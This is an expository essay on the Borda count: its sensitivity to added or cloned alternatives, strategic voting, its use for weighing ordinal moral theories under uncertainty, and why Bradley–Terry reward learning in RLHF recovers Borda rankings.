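In the nine-voter profile, any rule that elects only a has a ratio of 10/11, so the measure of every such rule is at most 0.91. Plurality rule can do far worse, with a ratio close to 1/(m − 1), or one ninth with ten alternatives. This happens when its winner has barely more than n/m first places and comes last on every other ballot, while a rival has almost as many first places and comes second on all the others.

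For a rule that elects a single winner, this measure is one divided by the rule's distortion when everyone's utilities equal their Borda points. Procaccia and Rosenschein made the same assumption to obtain lower distortions, and Boutilier and colleagues call the assumption "extremely restrictive". The Borda count gets a perfect score by construction, so the measure can't be evidence that the Borda count tracks welfare. It is useful to someone who already accepts Borda scores as the goal and wants to know how much lower the winner's score could be under a different voting rule.

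## What happens when alternatives are added or voters misreport?

An alternative's Borda score is the number of times voters rank it above another alternative, so it depends on which other alternatives are on the list. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer a to b and the other 40 prefer b to a. A third alternative, d, is then added, which everyone ranks below b and which the 40 rank above a. The score of a rises from 60 to 120 and that of b from 40 to 140, so b overtakes a even though no voter has changed their ranking of the two.

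| | Without d | With d |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the 60% | a, b | a, b, d |
| Ranking of the 40% | b, a | b, d, a |
| Average Borda scores | a 0.6, b 0.4 | a 1.2, b 1.4, d 0.4 |

Adding d puts b ahead of a, although no one's utility from either has changed. If everyone gets 10 from their favourite of the two and 6 from the other, average utility is 8.4 for a and 7.6 for b, with or without d. If Borda points measured welfare, adding d would have raised the welfare from b by 1 point per voter and the welfare from a by only 0.6.

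### How far inferior alternatives can go

Everyone prefers b to d, so d is Pareto-dominated. An alternative is Pareto-efficient if no other is better for everyone. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, points out that adding enough well-chosen dominated alternatives can make any Pareto-efficient alternative the Borda winner.

Adding copies of a candidate c can make c the Borda winner. Suppose every voter finds the copies slightly worse than c, so that they come directly below c on every ballot. Each copy then gives c one more point from every voter, but gives a rival one more point only from voters who rank that rival above c. So with each copy, c gains one point on a rival for every voter who prefers c to that rival. If each rival has at least one such voter, enough copies will put c ahead of them all. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) prove this in *Cloning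 in Elections*. They also prove that if every voter prefers the same rival to c, no number of copies will make c win.

In the nine-voter profile from earlier sections, c comes last with 6 points, behind b with 11 and a with 10. Because only two voters prefer c to b, each added copy of c narrows b's lead by two points, so c needs three copies to overcome the five-point gap. With three copies added, c wins with 33 points to b's 32 and a's 25, even though c had the smallest utility sum in both sets of utilities that first illustrated this profile.

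Under the Borda count, adding alternatives can overturn even a large majority's preference. If 99 per cent of voters prefer a to b, b wins once the list includes 99 slightly inferior copies of b.

Quiggin (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, argues that the Borda count would be "completely unworkable" if anyone could stand for election. The paper's example has an electorate that is 60 per cent Blue and 40 per cent Red. Each group ranks all of its own party's candidates above the other's, and everyone agrees on the order within each party. The best Red candidate then wins whenever the Red party enters more than one and a half times as many candidates as the Blue party, so the result depends on how many candidates each party nominates.

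Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, thinks that the strategic use of this device "is not greatly to be feared" but that it reveals a defect in the Borda count. Counting every step in a ranking as equal penalises an alternative for being unlike the others, because it has no similar alternatives to rank above. Dummett suggests using the ballots to estimate how dissimilar voters find the alternatives, and adjusting the steps accordingly. This adjustment often, but not always, reverses the effect of adding an alternative, and he doubts that the effect should always be reversed.

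A committee that controls its own list can prevent rival groups from competing to nominate alternatives, but the defect Dummett identified remains. For example, a planner who compares five versions of a road scheme with one railway can unintentionally distort the scores.

### Near-duplicates

Alternatives are clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, in any order. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the idea in 1987, recalled running for class treasurer at age 12 and nominating his only rival's best friend. He won with 13 votes to 12 and 11. A clone takes votes from the original under plurality rule, but can give it extra points under the Borda count.

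How much a clone helps c depends on whether voters agree that the clone is worse. If they are evenly split over which is better, each clone brings c an average of half a point per voter instead of a full point. c then gains on a rival only if a majority prefers c to that rival. In the nine-voter profile, a beats both rivals head to head, so adding three clones of a is enough to make one of the four win, however voters order the four. They average 23.5 points, while b has 23 and c has 18.

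Clones can also decide a contest between two other alternatives. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank a, c, b, d and one ranks d, c, b, a. The Borda count elects a, with 9 points to 8 for c. If three clones replace b, c wins by 16 to 15, however the voters order the clones. The winner changes even though no voter ranks b first or changes their order of a and c.

### Evidence or a plant?

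Maskin's modified IIA lets a third alternative affect the order of two others. He defends this by arguing that the third alternative's place in a ranking is evidence of how far apart the other two are. Whether it is evidence depends on how the third alternative got onto the list.

Suppose one of the 40 per cent prefers b to a by either 0.1 or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we think the two equally likely. If the alternative d is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, it has a 10 per cent chance of landing between a and b if the gap is small and a 50 per cent chance if it is large. Finding d there raises the probability of the large gap from 1/2 to 5/6. But if someone created d as a slightly worse version of b, it would land just below b in either case, so its position gives no information about the gap and the probability stays at 1/2.

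Nehring draws a similar distinction. Some added alternatives are obviously inferior versions of an existing one, such as the same option with a few pennies thrown away. We could have predicted where voters would rank these, and he sees no argument at all for changing the choice. If we know the alternatives only by their labels, he grants that where voters rank them may be "some, perhaps slight reason" to change it. But he objects that the Borda count lets enough of these slight reasons overturn any majority.

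That objection is less decisive than it looks. If 1 per cent of voters really did rank all 99 unrelated alternatives between b and a, and the other 99 per cent ranked none there, the small group would probably see an enormous difference between a and b, and the large group almost none. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, b would then have the higher expected total utility, and the Borda count also ranks b above a.

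But voters would hardly ever rank unrelated alternatives this way. Even if d is the only alternative added, and all orderings of the three alternatives are equally likely, a voter puts d directly below b one time in three. The chance that 100 independent voters all do so is less than one in 10⁴⁷. A planner who sees this pattern should infer that d is a version of b, even if no one says so.

Maskin assumes that society chooses its voting rule before it knows the alternatives. Even then, the people who later propose alternatives will know the rule and can choose proposals that exploit it.

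### Weighting the comparisons

Nehring's remedy keeps the Borda count's head-to-head comparisons but gives them different weights. In a generalised Borda rule, the score of x is

Σₑ wₑ × (share of voters who prefer x to e),

where the weights wₑ add up to one and may depend on the ballots, and x gets a share of one half against itself. The ordinary Borda count gives every alternative the same weight. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, that means a weight of 1/3 for d, but a beats b as long as d's weight is below 1/5.

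Nehring justifies these rules by a criterion he calls ordinal efficiency. One alternative ordinally dominates another if it does better than the other in head-to-head comparisons with every alternative, including the comparison between the two themselves. An alternative is ordinally efficient if no other alternative or lottery over alternatives dominates it in roughly this sense. Nehring proves that the efficient alternatives are exactly those with the highest score for some choice of weights. He also proves that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects an alternative that another dominates.

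The criterion uses only voters' rankings. It rules out any alternative that loses every head-to-head vote, but it does not guarantee high total utility. Suppose everyone ranks x second among four or more alternatives, and voters are spread evenly over all possible rankings of the others. Then x dominates all the others. Nehring counts this against plurality rule and other rules that can elect only someone's first choice. But a second choice may be worthless to everyone, which is why the Borda count's distortion is infinite.

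Ordinal efficiency does not determine the weights. Giving no weight to Pareto-dominated alternatives is enough to make a win again in the example. Nehring proposes specific weights in the Pluri-Borda rule, which weights each alternative by the share of voters who rank it first. The score of x is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers x to the favourite of another randomly chosen voter, counting a tie as half. With d on the list, a scores 0.54 and b scores 0.44. The three inferior copies of c also have no effect, because no one ranks them first.

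Two axioms lead to these weights. Dominated alternatives must have zero weight, and when electorates merge, the new weights must be the average of the old ones, weighted by the number of voters in each electorate. If everyone in a group has the same ranking, their first choice dominates everything else and gets all the weight. Any electorate is a merger of such groups, so each alternative's weight must be the share of voters who rank it first.

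In the nine-voter profile, the Pluri-Borda rule elects b, by 43/81 to 42.5/81 for a. Every voter ranks b and c next to each other, so the two are clones, but if c drops out, a wins by five votes to four. Nehring proves that adding a clone doesn't change the result under his rule if the clone ties head to head with the original or if every voter ranks it below the original. Neither is true of c, which loses to b by 7 to 2. He thinks b deserves credit for doing so much better against c than a does.

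A second drawback, that an alternative can lose because some voters rank it higher, is harder to accept. If the two voters who rank c, b, a move b into first place, c has no first places left and loses its weight. The choice then depends only on the vote between a and b, so a wins instead of b. Nehring replies that the objection assumes everything else stays the same, whereas the change in ballots also changes which comparisons are informative. This is a coherent defence of a voting rule, but it is awkward for a measure of welfare, because if b has become better for two people and worse for no one, its total utility cannot have fallen.

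Nehring does not claim that first places are the ideal weights. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, the slides for a later talk, Nehring (2023) still lists "severe reliability issues" as the problem with inferring intensity from places in a ranking, and describes Pluri-Borda as "informative yet reliable".

### Burying a rival

Voters can change the result by misreporting their preferences. When someone objected that his method was open to manipulation, Borda is said to have replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men". The best-known tactic is burying, in which a voter ranks a strong rival to their favorite below its true place in their preferences.

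The five majority voters in the nine-voter profile prefer a to b and b to c. If everyone is honest, b wins. Suppose some of the five bury b by reporting the ranking a, c, b, while the other four voters stay honest.

| Voters who bury b | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 6 | b |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | a and b tie |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | a |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 9 | a |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 | a and c tie |
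| 5 | 10 | 6 | 11 | c |

Two or three voters get what they want, but if all five try, they elect their own last choice.

Whether successful burying is bad depends on the utilities. If each of the five gets 10 from a, 9 from b and 0 from c, electing a instead of b lowers the utilitarian sum from 75 to 50, and each of them has 1 unit to gain from burying b and 9 to lose if c wins. If they get only 1 from b, electing a raises the sum from 35 to 50, and each has 9 units to gain and 1 to lose. So the less the five get from b, the stronger their incentive to bury it, and the better the effect on the sum if they succeed.

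### One manipulator among honest voters

Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated elections in which one voter knows every other ballot and casts the ballot that gives them the best result, while everyone else votes honestly. They had in mind a small panel, such as judges at a sporting event, where one member might learn how the others will vote. They tested 15 scoring rules on nine kinds of electorate, with 10,000 profiles for each setting. Most tests had ten voters and between 3 and 100 candidates. Two used real data, on sushi preferences and skating judges' rankings, and varied the number of voters instead of the number of candidates.

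They measured welfare by the Borda points in voters' true rankings, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Borda welfare" is the average number of points voters give the winner, "Rawls welfare" is the lowest number any voter gives it, and "Nash welfare" is the geometric mean of the points voters give it.

Manipulation usually lowered welfare. The loss was greatest under rules with large point gaps between the lowest ranks, because one voter could nearly veto a candidate by ranking them last. The loss under the Borda count was "tangible" but far smaller. Manipulation often raised welfare under plurality rule, which still gave the lowest welfare in most settings.

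The best rule after manipulation depended on the electorate:

- When all rankings were equally likely, the Borda count still gave the highest Borda welfare with fewer than about 25 candidates. With more, a version that gives points only to the top half of each ballot did better.
- When voters and candidates had positions on a line or in a square, the Borda count was best with fewer than about 12 candidates. With more, giving one point to each candidate in a voter's top half was best.
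- When voters mostly agreed on the order, rules with large steps at the top did well, because the consensus choice built up a lead that one voter could not overcome. With the skating data, it took about 50 honest voters to make the Borda count safe from the manipulator.

For the Borda count, however, manipulation can only lower the main measure, Borda welfare, or leave it unchanged, because the honest Borda winner has the highest possible Borda welfare in every profile. These simulations can therefore show only how large the loss is. They also assign the same utilities to everyone with the same ranking, so these voters have no differences in intensity that a false ballot could reveal.

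Misreporting can even raise Borda welfare under plurality rule, because the honest winner often has a low Borda score. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) studies plurality voters who change their ballots one after another until no one wants to change again. If utilities are Borda points and all rankings are equally likely, even the worst winner that can result from these changes has higher welfare, on average, than the honest winner. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 voters, however, the average gain was close to zero, because in many profiles no one had a reason to change their ballot.

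Ianovski and colleagues also describe two studies with other kinds of strategic voter. In 2012, Tyler Lu and colleagues simulated groups of manipulators with incomplete information, using a model fitted to election data from Dublin West. The groups often changed the Borda winner, but the honest voters never lost more than 5 per cent of their welfare, since it is easier to elect a candidate who already has wide support. In Anna Bassi's 2015 laboratory experiments, by contrast, groups of five people voted for money on four candidates, and plurality rule produced higher total payoffs than either the Borda count or approval voting.

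### Can misreporting raise total utility?

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, argues that the Borda count can still reflect social welfare when voters misreport, because whether someone misreports depends on how strongly they feel about the alternatives. Strategic ballots can therefore carry information about intensity that honest rankings leave out.

Lehtinen simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters, 2,000 for each combination of settings. Each voter receives a noisy signal of what the Borda scores would be if everyone were honest, and uses it to estimate each candidate's chance of outscoring another. The voter can then bury their second choice, or compromise by moving it into first place. For burying, the expected gain is

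(1 − 2|p − ½|) × (U₁ − U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the voter's utilities from their first and second choices, and p is the probability that the first outscores the second. The gain is largest when the race between them is close. The voter subtracts an expected loss, which reflects the risk of electing their last choice, and buries the second choice if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a voter gets utility 0.9 from their first choice and 0.1 from their last. They think their first choice has a 70 per cent chance of outscoring their second and an 80 per cent chance of outscoring their last, and that their second has a 70 per cent chance of outscoring their last. If the second choice is worth 0.5 to them, burying it has an expected gain of 0.24 and an expected loss of about 0.04, for a net gain of 0.20. If it is worth only 0.3, the net gain is 0.32. A voter who buries only when the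 net gain exceeds 0.25 would therefore bury the second choice when it is worth 0.3 but not when it is worth 0.5, so the ballot now gives some information about how strong the voter's preferences are.

At that threshold, which Lehtinen considers the most realistic, 10 to 12 per cent of voters misreported. The candidate with the largest utilitarian sum won more often than under honest voting. The improvement was greatest when one candidate was typically a well-liked second choice and another a barely tolerable second choice. The well-liked candidate then gained many strategic votes and lost few. Noisier information reduced the benefit only slightly.

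With a threshold of zero, however, about 60 per cent of voters misreported, and strategic voting lowered the success rate if intensity had little or no connection with the ranking. When voters could bury but not compromise, strategic voting helped only if that connection was strong. In every case, strategic voting made the election of a Condorcet winner less likely, so someone who judges elections by majority preference would draw the opposite conclusion from the same simulations.

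Strategic ballots are less informative about differences in what people have at stake. If we double all of one voter's utilities, the expected gain and loss from misreporting both double, so with a threshold of zero the voter casts the same ballot. With a positive threshold, people with more at stake misreport more often, but only because we assume that everyone is equally reluctant to misreport, as measured on a common scale of utility.

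In a later article, Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, gives an example with 19 voters. With the candidates renamed, it is:

| Voters | Ranking | Utilities, in that order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | x, y, z | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| 3 | y, x, z | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| 5 | y, z, x | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 5 | z, x, y | 1, 0.9, 0 |

If everyone is honest, y wins with 22 points to 20 for x and 15 for z. But x has the largest sum of utilities, 10.8 to 10.4 for y. If three of the five voters who rank z first compromise by moving x to the top, x beats y by 23 points to 22. These voters like x almost as much as z, so they have good reason to do this.

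The three voters who rank y, x, z have just as strong a reason to respond. If they bury x, its score falls back to 20 and y wins again. Lehtinen's result requires that they not notice the threat. Here strategic voting elects the candidate with the largest sum because one group understands the situation better than another, not because it cares more.

Lehtinen concludes that comparing voting rules by the axioms that distinguish them is misguided, because strategic voting can make any rule violate its own distinguishing axioms. This seriously challenges axiomatic arguments for using the Borda count in elections. The challenge is weaker when a planner already knows people's true rankings and wants to know what they imply about welfare.

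The simulation results also depend on what voters believe about one another. In the study by Ianovski and colleagues, the manipulator knows that everyone else is honest, so the tactic never backfires and no one retaliates. Lehtinen's voters also base their beliefs on honest scores, but many of them misreport at the same time. They avoid a disastrous outcome mainly because their rankings vary enough that strategic votes for a candidate offset strategic votes against it.

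That balance is fragile in the nine-voter profile. An honest poll would show b one point ahead of a, with c well behind. If all five majority voters find b far worse than a and respond to the poll by ranking b last, they elect c, which has the smallest utility sum. If the two voters who rank c first also respond, moving b to the top to keep a out, they elect a instead, which has the largest utility sum. The scores are then 10 for a, 9 for c and 8 for b.

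## Can the Borda count weigh moral theories that only rank options?

In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed using the Borda count when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. The person treats each theory as a voter and gives it votes in proportion to their credence, or degree of belief, in it. Strategic voting is not a concern here, because a moral theory can't misreport its ranking.

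Such a person might instead treat moral uncertainty like any other risk. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and is treating a man and two chimpanzees for the same illness. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or the same moral value as human welfare.

| Who gets the drug | If it has no value | If it has the same value | Expected moral value |
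|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| The chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the drug nearly cures the man and half cures each chimpanzee, and it has the highest expected moral value.

The calculation works only if every theory supplies magnitudes and all the magnitudes are in the same unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that neither condition always holds. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask which difference is larger. Kant's theory would then be merely ordinal, meaning that it only ranks options. Other theories have magnitudes but share no unit. Utilitarianism requires killing one person to save fifty and a theory of rights forbids it, yet nothing seems to settle whether killing is more wrong under the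 rights theory than refusing to kill is under utilitarianism.

### Theories as voters

One response is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which in Arrow's terms makes that theory a dictator. Another is to choose the option most likely to be best. MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Julia to reject both. Julia is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would postpone his acquittal and make a riot much less likely.

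| Theory | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Duty-based | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Both responses lead Julia to convict. They ignore that a retrial is first or second under every theory, while a conviction is last under theories with a combined credence of 65 per cent. The Borda count multiplies each theory's points by its credence. A conviction scores 2 × 35 = 70, a retrial 35 + 2 × 34 + 31 = 134, and an acquittal 34 + 2 × 31 = 96, so Julia should call for a retrial. To handle ties, the book's definition of an option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Without ties, this gives the same order.

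The case counts strongly against the two rivals but gives little support to the Borda count's equal steps between ranks. A retrial wins under any scoring rule that makes a second place worth more than 1/66 of a first. It also beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so every Condorcet method selects it too.

### When credences change

MacAskill and colleagues compare the choice between Borda and Condorcet to a tennis tournament. One player wins every match, but each time only in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which of the two should count as the winner.

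Their main argument against Condorcet methods concerns what happens when a person learns something. Suppose x ranks above y under some theory, and x is also the better choice overall. More credence in that theory should not make y the better choice. They call this condition updating consistency, and illustrate it with a military commander who has four options and five theories. With the options renamed, her credences before and after she hears a new argument for the last theory are:

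| Ranking | Before (sixteenths) | After (twentieths) |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | 5 | 5 |
| z, w, x, y | 3 | 3 |
| z, w, y, x | 3 | 3 |
| x, y, z, w | 4 | 4 |
| y, z, x, w | 1 | 5 |

The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet method, selects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Before the argument it selects z, which loses to y by 10 to 6. Afterwards z loses to y by 14 to 6, and the method selects x, whose worst defeats are by 11 to 9. But the theory that has just gained support ranks z above x. Some Condorcet methods avoid this problem with three options, but Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that none always avoids it with four or more.

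Before the argument, the Borda count selects w, with 27 points to 26 for x. Afterwards it selects z, with 32 points to 31 for y. The theory that gained support ranks w last and z second. All scoring rules satisfy updating consistency, because extra credence in a theory never adds more points to an option than to one the theory ranks higher.

MacAskill and colleagues use cancellation, the axiom from Young's theorem, to argue that a scoring rule should have equal steps between ranks. If Julia gave half her credence to a theory that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit and half to a theory that ranks them in reverse, cancellation would require all three to tie. To the objection that a retrial is safer, they reply that preferring it for this reason is the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion. Since they favour risk neutrality when magnitudes are available, they favour it here too.

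This answer assumes that the values of the options can be averaged. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a middle option and an even gamble on the best and the worst only if the middle option is worth the average of the two. A merely ordinal theory doesn't define an average, so Julia can't use risk neutrality to conclude that a retrial is halfway between the best and the worst options.

### How many options are there?

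A runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man into its path. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30 per cent credence in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two options equally below it. Her remaining 30 per cent is in a sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first, the switch second and pushing last.

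| | Do nothing | Flick the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way to flick the switch | 40 | 50 | −90 |
| Two ways, left or right | 60 | 50 each | −160 |

The direction in which the switch is flicked makes no moral difference, but counting the two directions as separate options changes the winner, much as adding clones of a candidate can in an election. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the original definition left out a measure, which gives each option a share of the space of possible options, with the shares adding up to one. An option's score under a theory is the total share of the options ranked below it minus the total share of those ranked above it. If each of the three options has a share of one third, and the two ways of flicking the switch split one of those shares, the scores are 13⅓, 16⅔ and −30 whether or not the two ways are counted separately.

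This solves the problem of splitting but leaves the shares unexplained. With Sophie's credences, flicking the switch wins only if pushing the man has a share of more than 2/7. Otherwise she should do nothing, which she is 60 per cent sure is best. It is hard to think of a fact about pushing the man that would settle whether its share is 1/3 or 1/4.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds that a measure doesn't help when a duplicate option is added. He makes the point about a related method, but it applies here too. Suppose workers install a second lever that does exactly what the first one does. If each of the four options now has a share of one quarter, doing nothing wins. One proposal takes the shares from a person's fundamental prior credences, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that a conscientious choice today should depend on those. Christian Tarsney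 (2019) also doubted that any natural measure would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result.

A measure also does not stop the choice from changing when an option disappears. In another of the book's cases, a manager has 30 per cent credence in the ranking a, b, c of three job applicants, 30 per cent in b, c, a and 40 per cent in c, a, b. The Borda count selects c, but if a withdraws, b beats c by 60 to 40. The manager could avoid this by scoring each applicant against all conceivable options, but no one knows how an applicant ranks among all of them. MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively accept that the choice depends on which options are available. They note that one standard objection to this dependence, that it encourages tactical voting, does not apply when the voters are theories.

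### Do the points invent magnitudes?

Tarsney (2017) raises a deeper objection in *Rationality and Moral Risk*. The Borda count adds up places across theories, so one step in one theory's ranking offsets one step in another's. Tarsney argues that this is arbitrary unless "hidden" magnitudes underlie the rankings, and according to a merely ordinal theory, there are none. The Borda count would then replace the theory a person believes in with a different one.

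MacAskill and colleagues treat Borda scores only as a way to reach a decision. They deny that the scores represent how choiceworthy an option is, which they say would "pretend that ordinal theories are really cardinal". They also restrict the Borda count to theories that only rank options. Suppose one theory gives three options the values 10, 9 and 0, and an equally credible one with no common unit gives them 0, 90 and 100. The Borda count ties all three, although the second option is nearly as good as the best one under each theory. For such cases they recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance, a measure of spread, before taking the expected value. This method selects the second option.

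The restriction answers the objection that the Borda count misdescribes theories, but it doesn't explain why steps in different theories' rankings should be traded one for one. Squared points would work just as well for reaching a decision and would also satisfy updating consistency. Only cancellation excludes them, and the defence of cancellation relies on an analogy with magnitudes.

Merely ordinal theories may also be rarer than people in this debate assume. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* considers three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. Under a merely ordinal theory, the second is worse than the first and the third is worse than both, but it isn't true that the third is a lot worse. The paper calls this absurd and suggests that most supposedly ordinal theories have imprecise magnitudes. Someone who accepts this should reject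 the Borda count's equal steps between adjacent options here, because the bombing is much further from the smaller gift than the two gifts are from each other.

Tarsney's own proposal in 2019 was the McKelvey uncovered set, which uses only head-to-head comparisons. Option A covers option B if A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other option. A person may choose any option that no other option covers. In the commander's case, the permitted options are w, x and z before the new argument and w, y and z after it. The theory that gained support ranks y first and x third, so replacing x with y is an improvement by its ranking. Under this rule, Sophie should do nothing, however many levers there are. The rule gives less guidance, however, since the manager may hire any of the three applicants.

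Moral theories also differ in more ways than whether they only rank options or also assign magnitudes. Tarsney notes in *Vive la Différence?* that some only sort options into permissible and impermissible, while others give one kind of value absolute priority over another. He tentatively defends combining theories in stages as the least bad approach. MacAskill and colleagues object to a version that first combines theories with a common unit and then applies the Borda count, because losing confidence in a theory that favours an option can make that option win. Suppose a theory with credence 4/9 only ranks the options, with a first, b second and c third. Two theories with a common unit give a, b and c the values 20, 10 and 0 (credence 2/9) and 0, 10 and 20 (credence 3/9). Combined, these two theories rank c first with a weight of 5/9, so c wins. If the person then abandons the theory that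 gives a the value 20, a wins instead.

### A plan that is worse under every theory

Gustafsson describes a problem that arises only when a person makes choices over time. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60 per cent. You don't know which. You will face the first choice below if the argument favours the first theory, and the second choice if it favours the second theory.

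| Choice | Option | Value under first theory | Value under second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Partisan | 5 | 1 |
| First | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Partisan | 1 | 5 |
| Second | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, the Borda count always follows the more credible theory, so you take the partisan option whatever you read. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, so your plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under that theory, while always compromising would give 4. The same is true under the second theory. You can therefore know in advance that another available plan has a higher expected value, whichever theory is true. A longer version of the case, in which you face the same choice whatever you read, gives the same result.

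You could instead apply the Borda count at the start to all four possible plans. Always compromising comes second under both theories and wins with an average of 2 points. The two mixed plans get 1.5 each, and always choosing the partisan option gets 1. Gustafsson replies that sticking to this plan means ignoring new moral evidence and treating one moment as special. The first objection is too strong, because you considered both possible arguments when you chose the plan. The second is harder to answer, since someone who first considers the matter after reading the argument would choose differently.

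Variance voting and the uncovered set fail in the same way as the Borda count, because if nothing connects the units of two theories, a choice between two options on which they disagree can depend only on credence. Gustafsson suggests that maximising expected moral value may still be the best approach, even with an arbitrary exchange rate between theories, because keeping to one rate avoids such plans.

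His calculation assumes that each theory has magnitudes, so it doesn't directly apply to theories that only rank options. But such theories can still rank whole plans. If both theories rank a plan of always compromising above a plan of always choosing the partisan option, the conflict arises again, even without magnitudes.

### Points with no utilities behind them

The statistical case for reading Borda scores as welfare assumes that an option's place in a ranking is evidence of its unknown utility. Nehring lists moral uncertainty as a possible application of ordinal methods because moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal", with no strengths of preference behind their rankings. Under such a theory, options have no utilities for Borda's equal steps to estimate. Distortion is also undefined, because there is no utilitarian sum to compare the winner against.

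A defender can still justify the points as a fair way to share influence. For theories without a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues aim to give each "equal say" in proportion to its credence. Like Borda's appeal to the equality of electors, this principle concerns power rather than welfare, and it could be right even if the points don't measure anything.

Someone who thinks a theory has magnitudes no one has worked out could try to estimate them from its ranking, as one might with a voter's ranking. But adding the estimates across theories would also require a common unit, and if the theories have none, there is no total to estimate.

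## Why does learning from pairwise comparisons produce Borda scores?

Unlike merely ordinal moral theories, chatbot users have utilities for a Borda score to estimate. Developers train chatbots partly by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. In a step called reward learning, they use the answers to fit one score per response. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under certain conditions, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores do, even if nobody intended to use the Borda count.

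### From comparisons to scores

Most reward learning uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which response x beats response y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r(x) is the score of x. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73 per cent. The model assumes that everyone has the same tastes and sometimes makes mistakes. In fact people differ, and the data often do not record who made a comparison or what they were looking for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, and prove that the fitted scores then follow the Borda order.

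Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins. If every pair comes up equally often, the best scores maximise the sum, over all pairs, of

p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + p(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Since the derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and p(x, y) and p(y, x) add up to one, this first-order condition simplifies to

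Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y),

where both sums run over every response y other than x. The right side is the Borda score of x divided by the number of people. The left side is the total that the model predicts. So the fitted model gets every response's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if x also competed against itself, turns the left side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y, including x. Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, one response has a higher score r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give this short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and trace the first-order condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

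Suppose the nine voters from earlier sections compare three responses, a, b and c. The fitted scores are 0.77 for b, 0.62 for a and 0 for c.

| | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| a beats c | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| b beats c | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Total for a | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Total for b | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Total for c | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model predicts that b usually beats a, although a wins 56 per cent of their comparisons. More data would not correct this, because no set of scores can match all three shares.

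The result changes if developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, which Halpern and colleagues say is common. Every p(x, y) is then 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking responses by this total is Copeland's method, which puts response a first.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features of a response so that it can also score responses nobody has compared. Changing one score then changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe another theorem showing that if scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank y above x even though everyone prefers x, which the Borda count never does. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit every comparison, and the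 weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that more detailed features let a model distinguish more responses but also expose more majority cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

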